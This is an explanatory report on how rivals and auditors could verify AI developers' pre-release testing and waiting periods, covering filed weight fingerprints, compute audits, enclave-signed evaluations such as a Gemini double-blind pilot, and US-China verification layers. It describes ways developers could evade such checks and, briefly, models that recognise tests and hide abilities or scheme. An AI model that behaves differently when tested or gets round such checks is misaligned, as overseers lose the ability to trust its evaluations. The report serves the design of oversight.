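A Reuters report, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days to commercial pressure. Häggström is harsher. He thinks Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same, and that this refusal is indefensible if the technology might destroy the world. Such a guarantee would require a way to check that the competitors had really waited.

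### When the model changes during the wait

Wang's wording restricts only internal use, so a legislature that also wanted to protect testing before release would have to extend the rule to release. Suppose it did, and set the wait at 14 days.

On day 0 the developer files the fingerprint of version A and starts to test it. On day 10 the testers find that the model gives dangerous answers about chemistry, and staff fine-tune it the same day to correct this. The developer releases the resulting version B on day 14, when it is only four days old. The auditor computes the fingerprint of the released weights and finds that it does not match the one on file, because the fine-tuning changed some of the weights.

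If the fingerprints must match exactly, the developer has to file B on day 10 and cannot release it before day 24. Three repairs, each made ten days into a waiting period, would delay the release to day 44. A developer might therefore leave minor flaws alone or stop looking for them.

Wang prefers the exact rule, but also mentions starting the clock from any checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar" to the one the developer deploys. She does not define the phrase. Some possible definitions follow.

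| B counts as A if | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The fingerprints match | Two short strings | Every repair restarts the wait |
| B had little extra training, such as 1 percent of A's compute | Training logs | A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's refusals |
| The weights changed little | Both files, or a trusted program that can read them | Small changes in weights can alter behaviour a great deal |
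| B gets similar results when testers repeat A's tests | Access to B | Rare new flaws go unnoticed |
| The developer made only changes on an approved list, such as compression | A record of each change | The developer may describe a change wrongly |

To apply the rule about weights, the auditor could treat each version as a long list of numbers and calculate

d = ‖B − A‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squares. If d is 0.01, the weights have moved by about 1 percent overall. This is precise, but it measures the wrong thing. Compressing a model changes nearly every weight and may hardly affect its answers, while a much smaller d can be enough to switch off a safeguard.

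Repeating the tests comes closest to checking what a competitor cares about, but it requires a large sample. If fine-tuning introduced a flaw that appeared once in 1,000 runs, a retest of 200 runs would miss it 82 percent of the time.

A compromise would require an exact match by default and give declared repairs a shorter wait. Version B might wait five days while testers repeated the tests A had already passed, so the developer could release it on day 15. The auditor would publish the two filing dates and the release date. A rival could then see that the developer had changed the model late and how long the new version had waited.

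### What the filing proves

A filed fingerprint proves that the weights existed by the filing date. They may be older, but that does not help a developer cheat. To start the waiting period early, it would have to file before the weights existed, and it cannot compute the fingerprint of a file it has not made yet.

A rival can check the filing date without trusting the auditor. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft technical standard, describes how to record a fingerprint in the blockchain of the digital currency Bitcoin, a public ledger that is extremely hard to rewrite. The service that keeps the fingerprint sends a hash of a signed statement to an anchoring service, which adds it to the ledger and returns a proof. Anyone with a copy of the ledger can check the proof without contacting either service. The record usually takes some hours to appear, which matters little when the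 waiting period lasts days. A Chinese developer and an American one could both rely on such a date even if neither accepted the other's choice of auditor.

The filing date does not show that anyone tested the model. A developer could file fingerprints of 50 versions on day 0, test one of them and release another on day 14, and all its filings would be in order. The date also does not show that employees did not use the model during the waiting period. A developer could even use a model whose fingerprint it had never filed.

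Customers also cannot tell whether the model they are using is the one on file. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) compares this with operating systems, where every component now normally has a published hash. For a hosted model, an inspector or secure hardware would have to compute the hash.

To check for early use, the auditor needs records of what the company's computers were doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a database of every job a developer runs and suggest using it to check waiting periods. When employees use a model, the entry would record the account, time, model, chip type and amount of text. It would usually also include the conversation, and would link to any research jobs the model started. The auditor could search for models still in their waiting period, read a sample of the conversations to see whether they were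 really safety tests, and follow the links to the research jobs.

But a database of compute can miss a small amount of forbidden use. Dean and Larsen think that extra measures could limit the error in their totals to about 6 percent, even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. For a developer with 500,000 chips, 6 percent of the compute available over 14 days is equivalent to 30,000 chips running day and night. If one copy of the new model needs eight chips, the developer could hide 3,750 copies. That much error is tolerable when the auditor wants to know whether research takes up a fifth of a company's compute or two thirds, but it is much too large for enforcing a rule that forbids a research team from using a new model for two weeks.

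Employees would be a useful second source, since hundreds of them know when a new model became available. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* reports that METR, for its November assessment, dated each of Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use it. An auditor could compare such dates with the filings. This would catch a company that gave everybody the model on day 5, but it could miss early access limited to ten researchers from day 1.

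The evidence of testing has to come from inspections. An embedded evaluator could make unannounced visits during the wait and check that the day's test log shows the filed fingerprint. This is harder between rival governments. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that technical tools for checking what AI computers are doing are not ready to use, so a treaty made today would have to rely on inspectors and satellites. Satellites cannot see what a data centre is computing, so a waiting period would depend on the inspectors.

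### How much a wait would slow AI research

Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod" for AI that improves AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates its effect with a simulation built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

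The delay is longer than the wait because the developer has to wait again for each new generation of models. It is still fairly short because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström made a rougher estimate by assuming six more generations, each with a 14-day wait, and no progress during the waits. That gives 84 days, more than twice the result of the simulation. Both estimates are well below the "extra year or two" that Amodei, in his September essay, hoped to gain from slowing down.

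The AI Futures Project also published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, in which Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians from wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. The effect would presumably be smaller under Wang's scheme, which covers only model families that are substantially more capable.

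The forecasts depend on a model of something that has never happened, so the exact number of days means little. The claim that the effect is small is more convincing, because a researcher who has to use last month's model can still do most of the work.

A national rule also affects the race with other countries. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies waited 60 days, a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that this probably requires an agreement with China. China and the United States would then each want to check the waits at the other's companies.

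A short wait could be worthwhile for testing even if it hardly slowed research. Two weeks in which only testers may use a model would give them a chance to find its flaws before employees relied on it. METR has asked for this since early 2025.

### Capping research compute instead

Dean and Larsen would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into research to make models more capable. In their illustration, the limit reduces this research from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, and 51 percent then goes to serving customers. Every two weeks, the company would publish how it had divided its compute. It would also describe its methods, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities research.

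A competitor would learn more from these disclosures than from a filing date, because they would put a rough upper limit on the compute the company could have spent on safety testing, which no current law makes public. The limit might be far above the true figure, since it also includes compute used for other work.

The weak point is classification, since Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely. They count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. A company close to its limit would have a reason to label doubtful projects as safety, and it might also hide some work on someone else's computers. Dean and Larsen suggest that a company first include the disclosure in its safety framework under SB 53, and later in a document that carries real legal liability, such as its financial reports. Anthropic became a listed company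 in November, so its investors could sue over a false figure.

Opinion is divided on whether a waiting period is better than a cap on AI R&D compute. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) judges a cap about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long run. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, prefers to block internal deployment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei is open to limiting compute but more enthusiastic about holding back models whose safeguards have not kept up, because this rewards companies for building safer technology. Outsiders checking Amodei's version would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, a dispute that a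 fixed date avoids.

Brinton suggests a simpler rule, under which developers could use only publicly released models for their own research. He calculates that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on the index that METR used. His rule would close this gap and let rivals test every model that a developer was using for research. But it would also give developers more reason to release models early, because they could not use a model for research until it was public. Without a minimum testing period, the rule could encourage the cuts to safety testing that competitors worry about.

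### Announced delays

Developers also say they have delayed models for safety reasons, which might reassure a competitor if it could check the claim. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

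A competitor could see only that OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and a company gains little by announcing that its model failed a test. But a competitor could not rule out that the model was also late for ordinary reasons, or find out whether OpenAI's staff kept using it.

Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed, but Amodei, its CEO, writes that it was pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he writes that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. The purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. Reuters and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips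 to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, also describe a delay to pretraining, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, calls it a training delay. Johnson instead describes a six-week delay to the release of the company's latest model.

The confusion probably arose because the essay describes two other delays. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. It also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring. The passages that Johnson quotes don't give the length of either delay. The limit on internal deployment is the most relevant to testing time and the hardest for a competitor to observe.

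Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's simulation suggests that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both could be right, because a company can lose six weeks on one model while its researchers keep working on methods for the next. Anthropic also says it is moving more than 100 technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues. If true, this is a greater sacrifice than an announcement, but rivals cannot count those people either.

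Even a real delay in public release can give a false impression of restraint. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding a model back from the public without also delaying development and internal use. During such a delay the company can use the model to build the next one, while outsiders have nothing to test.

A developer could make its delays a little easier to check by filing a fingerprint of its plans in advance. In September it might give an auditor the fingerprint of a document saying that pretraining would begin on 10 November. If it later announced a delay, it could publish the document, and anyone could confirm that it had not invented the original date afterwards. It could still have chosen a date it never expected to meet. An embedded evaluator could look for signs of this, such as a failure to reserve chips or prepare data for November.

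## Proof from secure hardware that the released model was tested

A filed fingerprint dates a model but does not show that anyone tested it. Secure hardware can provide some evidence of testing. A developer could run an agreed set of tests inside a protected part of a chip, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. It could then give its rivals a signed record of which tests ran, on which weights and with what result. The rivals would not see the weights or the test questions.

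An enclave encrypts its memory, so the owner of the computer cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the enclave's software, so outsiders can check which program is running.

### From agreed tests to a signed result

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a full procedure. Suppose a developer wants to convince a competitor that it tested its new model on 5,000 questions about biological weapons, which an outside auditor wrote and keeps secret.

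1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. A computer starts a fresh enclave, which creates a public key and a private key. The chip signs a report containing the public key and a fingerprint of the enclave's software.
3. The developer and the auditor check the report. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can open them, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
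4. The enclave decrypts everything, computes the fingerprints and runs the tests.
5. The chip signs the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. After the release, each enclave that serves customers computes the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded, and stops if it differs from the one in the log.

The signed statement in step 5 has the form

Sign(H(weights), H(test code), H(questions), H(software), score)

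where H stands for a fingerprint. If the auditor had loaded only 500 of the 5,000 questions, or the developer had loaded an earlier checkpoint, one of the fingerprints would be different.

No single party holds all the keys. The enclave's private key exists only in its encrypted memory and is lost when the enclave shuts down. The key that signs the result is derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for that key in a published certificate. The competitor needs no secret key to check the signature against this certificate. From the check it learns the fingerprints, the score and the date of the log entry, but nothing about the model's design or the test questions.

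The software's fingerprint is useful only if people know what the software does. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, therefore propose building the software from public source code in a way that gives anyone who rebuilds it the same fingerprint. A competitor could rebuild it itself or pay someone it trusts to do so.

Developers may still want to hide parts of the code that runs their model because it contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting developers redact those parts, provided a tool confirms that the hidden code calls only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

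### The Attestable Audits experiment

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which run on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that AI companies normally use. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, after compressing its weights to 4 bits each to save memory. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. For comparison, they ran the same tests on a processor without an enclave and ran an uncompressed version of the model on a GPU.

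| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct general-knowledge answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the enclave costs 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure they report, 21.7 times, is for the processor without an enclave. Most of the difference comes from using an ordinary processor, since the enclave itself only about doubles the cost. They expected GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times.

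The compressed model also got fewer answers right, partly because of the compression and partly because it had less room for text. A competitor might reasonably ask how much they can infer about the full model from this score. The design includes an optional step in which an enclave compresses the full model and the chip signs a statement linking the two models' fingerprints. This would prevent a developer from passing off some other change as compression.

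Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the same step could cover fine-tuning. This would help honest developers who, like OpenAI, run some tests on a variant that almost never refuses. If an enclave made that variant from the release candidate, a rival could see that the two files were related even though their fingerprints differed.

The last step, matching the deployed model to the tested one, is the most demanding because the developer has to serve its customers from enclaves too. In the Cambridge design, every reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested weights and their score. A customer who received instructions for making a nerve agent could show a regulator this statement as proof of which model had produced them.

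Apple's Private Cloud Compute already uses similar checks. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* explains that the user's device determines whether an Apple server is running acceptable software, and the servers reject devices that cannot perform this check. Apple also publishes every version of the software for inspection. An AI developer would need a similar system, because otherwise it could show inspectors a few enclaves and serve most customers from ordinary computers. The fingerprint should cover the model's standing instructions and filters as well as its weights, since they also affect its behavior.

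### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested one of Google's Gemini models in an enclave on a modern AI chip. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British AISI used only public material. The model in that trial was GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and the test had five questions.

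This time the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private, and the enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They came from the reserve set of a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, so no model had ever been given them. AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, encrypted the questions and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private tests for harmful content.

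Speed was no longer much of an obstacle. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure that puts the enclave's overhead below 5 percent, and they found that legal agreements and code review were now the main bottlenecks.

The pilot fell short of the full procedure in several ways. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model, because part of it was proprietary and too difficult to replace, but agreed to go ahead. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same fingerprint, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running.

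A competitor would worry most about that last weakness. According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer do not collude to break it. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, so the company under test controlled much of the equipment meant to check it.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that nobody published a safety score. The model had been on general sale since July 2025, and the pilot included no step to check that the tested weights matched the ones serving customers. A rival would therefore have learned that the method works on a real product, but nothing about how Google had tested that product before release.

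The pilot also needed only one chip, which had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes and would need at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of many chips as their next goal.

These results broadly fit Scher and Thiergart's earlier forecast in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of such tests to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined government. They thought most of the verification methods they surveyed needed years of research, and that physical inspections could often substitute until the technology was ready.

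### Tang's proposal

Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, would apply the technique to the tests that developers already describe in their system cards. The Cambridge design gives the public a single score. Tang wants secure hardware to record the whole run, including complete transcripts and fingerprints of the inputs, because outsiders cannot now tell whether a transcript leaves anything out. The name of each deployed version would include the model's fingerprint, so customers would notice if "Model 4.5" changed overnight.

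The developer would also deposit a copy of the deployed model with a third party and promise when the copy would become public, perhaps once publicly available models had overtaken it on every risk that developers track. Anyone could then rerun the original tests and compare the answers with the transcripts.

A developer that had faked its results would almost certainly be caught, though perhaps two years late. In the opening example, the developer gains 100 by cutting the tests, so certain exposure deters it only if the loss is still above 100 when the exposure comes. If customers and regulators care a third as much about cut tests once the model is two years old, a loss that would have been 300 at release shrinks to 100, which is no longer enough to deter the developer. Developers would also have to agree to give away their old models, which few of the leading American companies do now.

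### Zero-knowledge proofs and sampled reruns

A zero-knowledge proof would not require a trusted chip. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, runs the model on a question, and computes a mathematical proof that those weights produced that answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. American and Chinese companies could both rely on it, since neither would have to trust a chip manufacturer.

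The drawback is that computing the proof is, according to Schnabl and colleagues, orders of magnitude slower than using an enclave. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their zkLLM system could prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 5,000 questions would take 52 days on one machine. Faster methods and more machines would shorten this, but proofs would take longer for the leading models, which are far larger, and for agents that work for hours, which produce far more text than a model answering a question.

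A basic proof of this kind also hides only the weights. The developer sees the questions because it has to run the model on them, and it could train its next model to answer them. Tang would use zero-knowledge proofs for a narrower purpose, to show that the deposited model produced particular outputs before it becomes public.

Checkers could instead rerun a random sample of the developer's tests, which is a good way to detect tests that never happened but a poor way to detect a few hidden failures. Suppose a developer submits 10,000 recorded answers and checkers repeat 300 of them, using 3 percent of the original compute. If the developer invented 100 of the answers, the checkers have a 95 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. But if the model gave only ten dangerous answers, the developer needs to replace only those ten, and the chance of catching it falls to 26 percent.

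A rerun has to produce the same answer as the original, but AI chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation. Tang would require software that removes this variation. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might also design code or data to fool a partial rerun, and list detecting this as an open problem. The checkers also need somewhere to run the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and call this "a tall order".

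Rerunning the tests shows what the model answers today, but not whether the developer ran them before release. A developer could release the model untested and run the tests a month later. To rule this out, the developer would have to file a fingerprint of its test transcripts before the release.

A workshop in May 2026 that drew more than 100 researchers and engineers had all three approaches on its programme, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Of the three, only enclaves can currently hide both the weights and the questions with tolerable overhead.

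### Attacks on the chip and distrust of its maker

A developer that extracted a chip's signing key could sign any score for tests it had never run. Schnabl and colleagues cite several earlier attacks on enclaves. They respond that every signed report identifies the software in use, so checkers can refuse versions with known flaws. This works for flaws that a software update can repair.

Secure hardware offers less protection against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to record the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves, in some cases including the keys that sign reports. With a signing key, an ordinary computer can pass for an enclave. Both manufacturers consider physical attacks like this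 outside the scope of what their enclaves protect against. That may be acceptable to a bank renting space in someone else's data centre, but an AI developer often owns the building that holds the chips, and so has the access this attack requires.

Unmitigated Risk argues that attacks on enclaves do not refute the approach, but only show that there is now a security boundary worth attacking and measuring. Between rivals, the enclave probably needs physical protection as well. It could sit in a neutral company's data centre, or inspectors could seal the machine and point a camera at it for the few days that the tests run, which is far easier than monitoring everything a developer does.

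One side may distrust a chip's certificate even if nobody can break the chip. Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon are all American, and a Chinese official could suspect that the American government had ordered one of them to sign a false certificate. An American official would have the same suspicion about a Chinese chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the tests on several makers' hardware, so that each side can choose which signature to trust.

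Using chips from two makers makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose each maker's chips have a 10 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the other's. The chance that neither signature can be trusted is then only 1 percent. But the weights and the questions are now in both enclaves, so the chance that at least one leaks them rises from 10 to 19 percent. A developer with valuable weights may prefer to use a single chip, even if its rival only partly trusts it.

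Another answer is to build hardware that both sides can examine. Baker and colleagues propose publishing the chip's design and scanning finished chips to check whether they match it. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor that sits beside the AI chip, in a case that destroys the processor if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought one version could be ready for existing chips in under two years. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed much of the necessary hardware as a research challenge.

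### Weak tests and repeated runs

An enclave can run an easy test as reliably as a hard one, so proof that a model passed doesn't show that the test was hard enough. Baker and colleagues treat the quality of the test as a separate problem, because a verified score shows only that the model met a technical rule, and somebody still has to work out whether the rule reduces the danger. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that cryptography can prove to outsiders what happened in a test without revealing a model's weights. But Dong, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects that American institutions write most of the standards by which American companies' models count as safe, and argues that rivals have to design the checks jointly.

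Two countries could write a test together without showing each other their questions. Each might write half of the test and seal it, and the enclave would run both halves and publish a score for each. If a model did well on its own country's half and badly on the other, its own country's half was probably too easy or the other half unfair. A hostile examiner might use the questions to find out what a rival's model can do, for instance in military hacking. Publishing only "pass" or "fail" instead of scores would reduce that risk.

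A developer can also get a misleading result from a good test by running it repeatedly. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers 6 percent of the time, and the standard allows at most 2 dangerous answers in a run of 100. The model has about a 6 percent chance of passing one run. If the developer can repeat the run 20 times and publish only the best, it has a 69 percent chance of getting at least one pass, and every signature on the published run would still be genuine.

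Companies have done something similar with ordinary benchmarks. Trask and colleagues cite research that found one company had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the top scorer. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta and says the testing took place before it released its Llama 4 models.

The Cambridge design makes it harder to repeat a test secretly, because every run needs a fresh enclave and the auditor has to encrypt the questions again for each one. The auditor therefore knows how many runs there were and can publish the number. But a developer that hosted the enclave could switch it off during a run that seemed to be going badly, for example because it was taking unusually long, and blame a power failure. If the log recorded the start of each run as well as the result, a rival could count the runs that never finished.

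The auditor could also tell from the log whether a developer had submitted 27 variants, since each would have its own fingerprint. The developer might have a good reason for trying so many. The auditor could then test the chosen variant on new questions, so that a lucky score in the first round would not count.

### Models that notice the test, and tests that no program captures

Dong notes that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A model may then behave well, or hide an ability so that its developer can release it. Matching fingerprints do not rule this out, because the same weights can behave differently in testing and after release.

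Secure hardware does allow some countermeasures. If the public service runs in enclaves, an auditor could send test questions through an ordinary customer account, mixed with everyday requests, and receive signed proof that the replies came from the tested weights. The enclave also holds the weights, so the agreed program could examine the model's internal activity for signs that it had detected the test. Outsiders can rarely do that now, because developers seldom hand over their weights. According to MINT Research, Apollo argues that scheming may appear partway through training and no longer be visible by the final checkpoint. A developer could address this by running the same sealed tests on every checkpoint it files.

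Enclaves are poorly suited to verifying open-ended testing by experts. A biologist who red-teams a model chooses each question after reading the previous answer, so the developers can't agree on the test code beforehand. The enclave could host the conversation and sign the transcript, which would prove that someone sent, say, 400 messages to these weights between Monday and Friday, but not that the sender was a biologist or was trying hard.

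More of this work may become checkable as developers automate it. Anthropic, for example, has begun to automate its search for jailbreaks. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of an AI system that both sides trust to carry out the evaluation. Such a system could run inside the enclave like any other test program, but a rival would first have to check that it tested models well, perhaps by hiding known flaws in a model and counting how many the system found.

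### Which parts of the testing effort it can prove

Secure hardware gives its strongest proof about which version of the model was tested. If the service runs in enclaves and the chip is sound, matching fingerprints prove that customers are using the tested weights. OpenAI said in 2025 that its tested checkpoints were nearly identical to the final o3, and it could have provided evidence of this kind.

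Secure hardware can also prove which automated tests ran, and so which risks they covered. If the developer had promised to run twelve sets of questions and the log listed eleven, a rival would see that one was missing without knowing what the questions were.

The amount of compute used in testing is nearly as easy to establish, because the test code fixes how many attempts the model gets and a developer could not secretly allow fewer. The chip could also sign the number of attempts and tokens, although developers might object that these figures help competitors estimate their costs.

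The evidence from calendar dates is weaker. The chip can show that a report is fresh by including a random number that a checker has just supplied. If the checker sends the number on 1 March and the report reaches the log on 4 March, the chip must have signed it between those dates. But a developer can stretch a short test over many days, so a long interval is weak evidence of effort.

The only evidence a chip could sign of the hours staff spent testing is the messages that somebody typed. A competitor worried that a developer had cut its experts' testing short would still need an auditor or an insider to check.

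An enclave also cannot prove that something did not happen. The log may show that a model passed every agreed test on 10 May, even though employees had been using a copy on other chips since April. To rule that out, a rival would need to know what the developer was running on its other chips.

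## Accounting for computing power between the United States and China

To learn what a developer is running on its other chips, a rival needs an account of all the developer's large computers. An American auditor could probably compile one for an American company. Compiling one would be much harder between the United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models and whose governments have little reason to believe each other.

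### What the two governments have agreed

In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 26 September, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue. In the Chinese wording, given in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue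 amid AI tensions* (2026).

The incident channel is for emergencies. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help both sides establish the facts early in a crisis. Earlier hotlines have not always worked. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Even if the channel worked perfectly, it would not alert either country to a skipped test unless the untested model caused an incident.

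On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the November round of talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed different aims in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: defining and grading serious risks, settling which incidents to report and how quickly, and bringing more countries into the discussion. Neither set of aims included a way to check a developer's tests. An exchange of best practices could teach Chinese officials how American companies test their models, but not whether a particular company had carried out those tests.

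Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither report mentions the exchange on testing or whether the separate dialogue round took place. On 24 November, a photo caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as scheduled for that month. In the accompanying article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

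The promise about military decisions is also hard to check. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons, and describes some checks on data centres as more workable.

### The calls for a verifiable slowdown

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. Quartz reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, wanted several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. In July, AI staff also called for international coordination on the pace of development and ways to verify it.

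Anthropic admitted that the nuclear precedent has limits. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," it wrote, and a developer that secretly continued training while the others paused could take the lead. Breaking a pause would at least leave a clear sign, because large training runs need many chips. The most useful methods proposed so far would look for that sign, but they are less suited to checking safety tests.

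### Six layers of checks

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of checks that two rival states could use together. Under one of their example rules, a developer could not deploy a frontier model on a large scale until it had measured how much the model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. The layers apply to computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

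The times in the table are based partly on Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates of how long several of these tools would take to develop.

| Layer | What it observes | What somebody must build | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Traces of the code, model and data that each chip used | Openly vetted designs that chipmakers adopt; insecure chips may need replacing | Simple versions are common; versions that could withstand a state need years of research |
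| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Taps that both sides have vetted, software to analyse the traffic, and a small trusted computer cluster | Under two years for one related device, by the 2024 estimate |
| Analog sensors | Physical signs of activity, such as power use | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, and a trusted cluster to repeat declared jobs | Years of research |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know about violations | Safe, confidential reporting channels | Soon, with little preparation |
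| Interviews | Staff members' answers, and contradictions between them | An agreement on access to staff | Soon, with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Nothing new in principle | Already possible |

A developer might declare that a data centre is serving an old, fully tested model while using it to train a new one. In the first layer, each chip would log traces of its work, and the traces of training would not match the declaration. This layer could leave less room for error than any other. But a government that controlled the chip's supplier or had extracted the chip's secret keys might forge the log.

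A network tap provides a second record, made outside the chip. Chips that train a model together exchange large updates, while separate groups of chips that serve customers need to exchange much less with each other. Inspectors could compare the recorded traffic with what the declared job would have produced. They could fit some taps to existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware around the chip.

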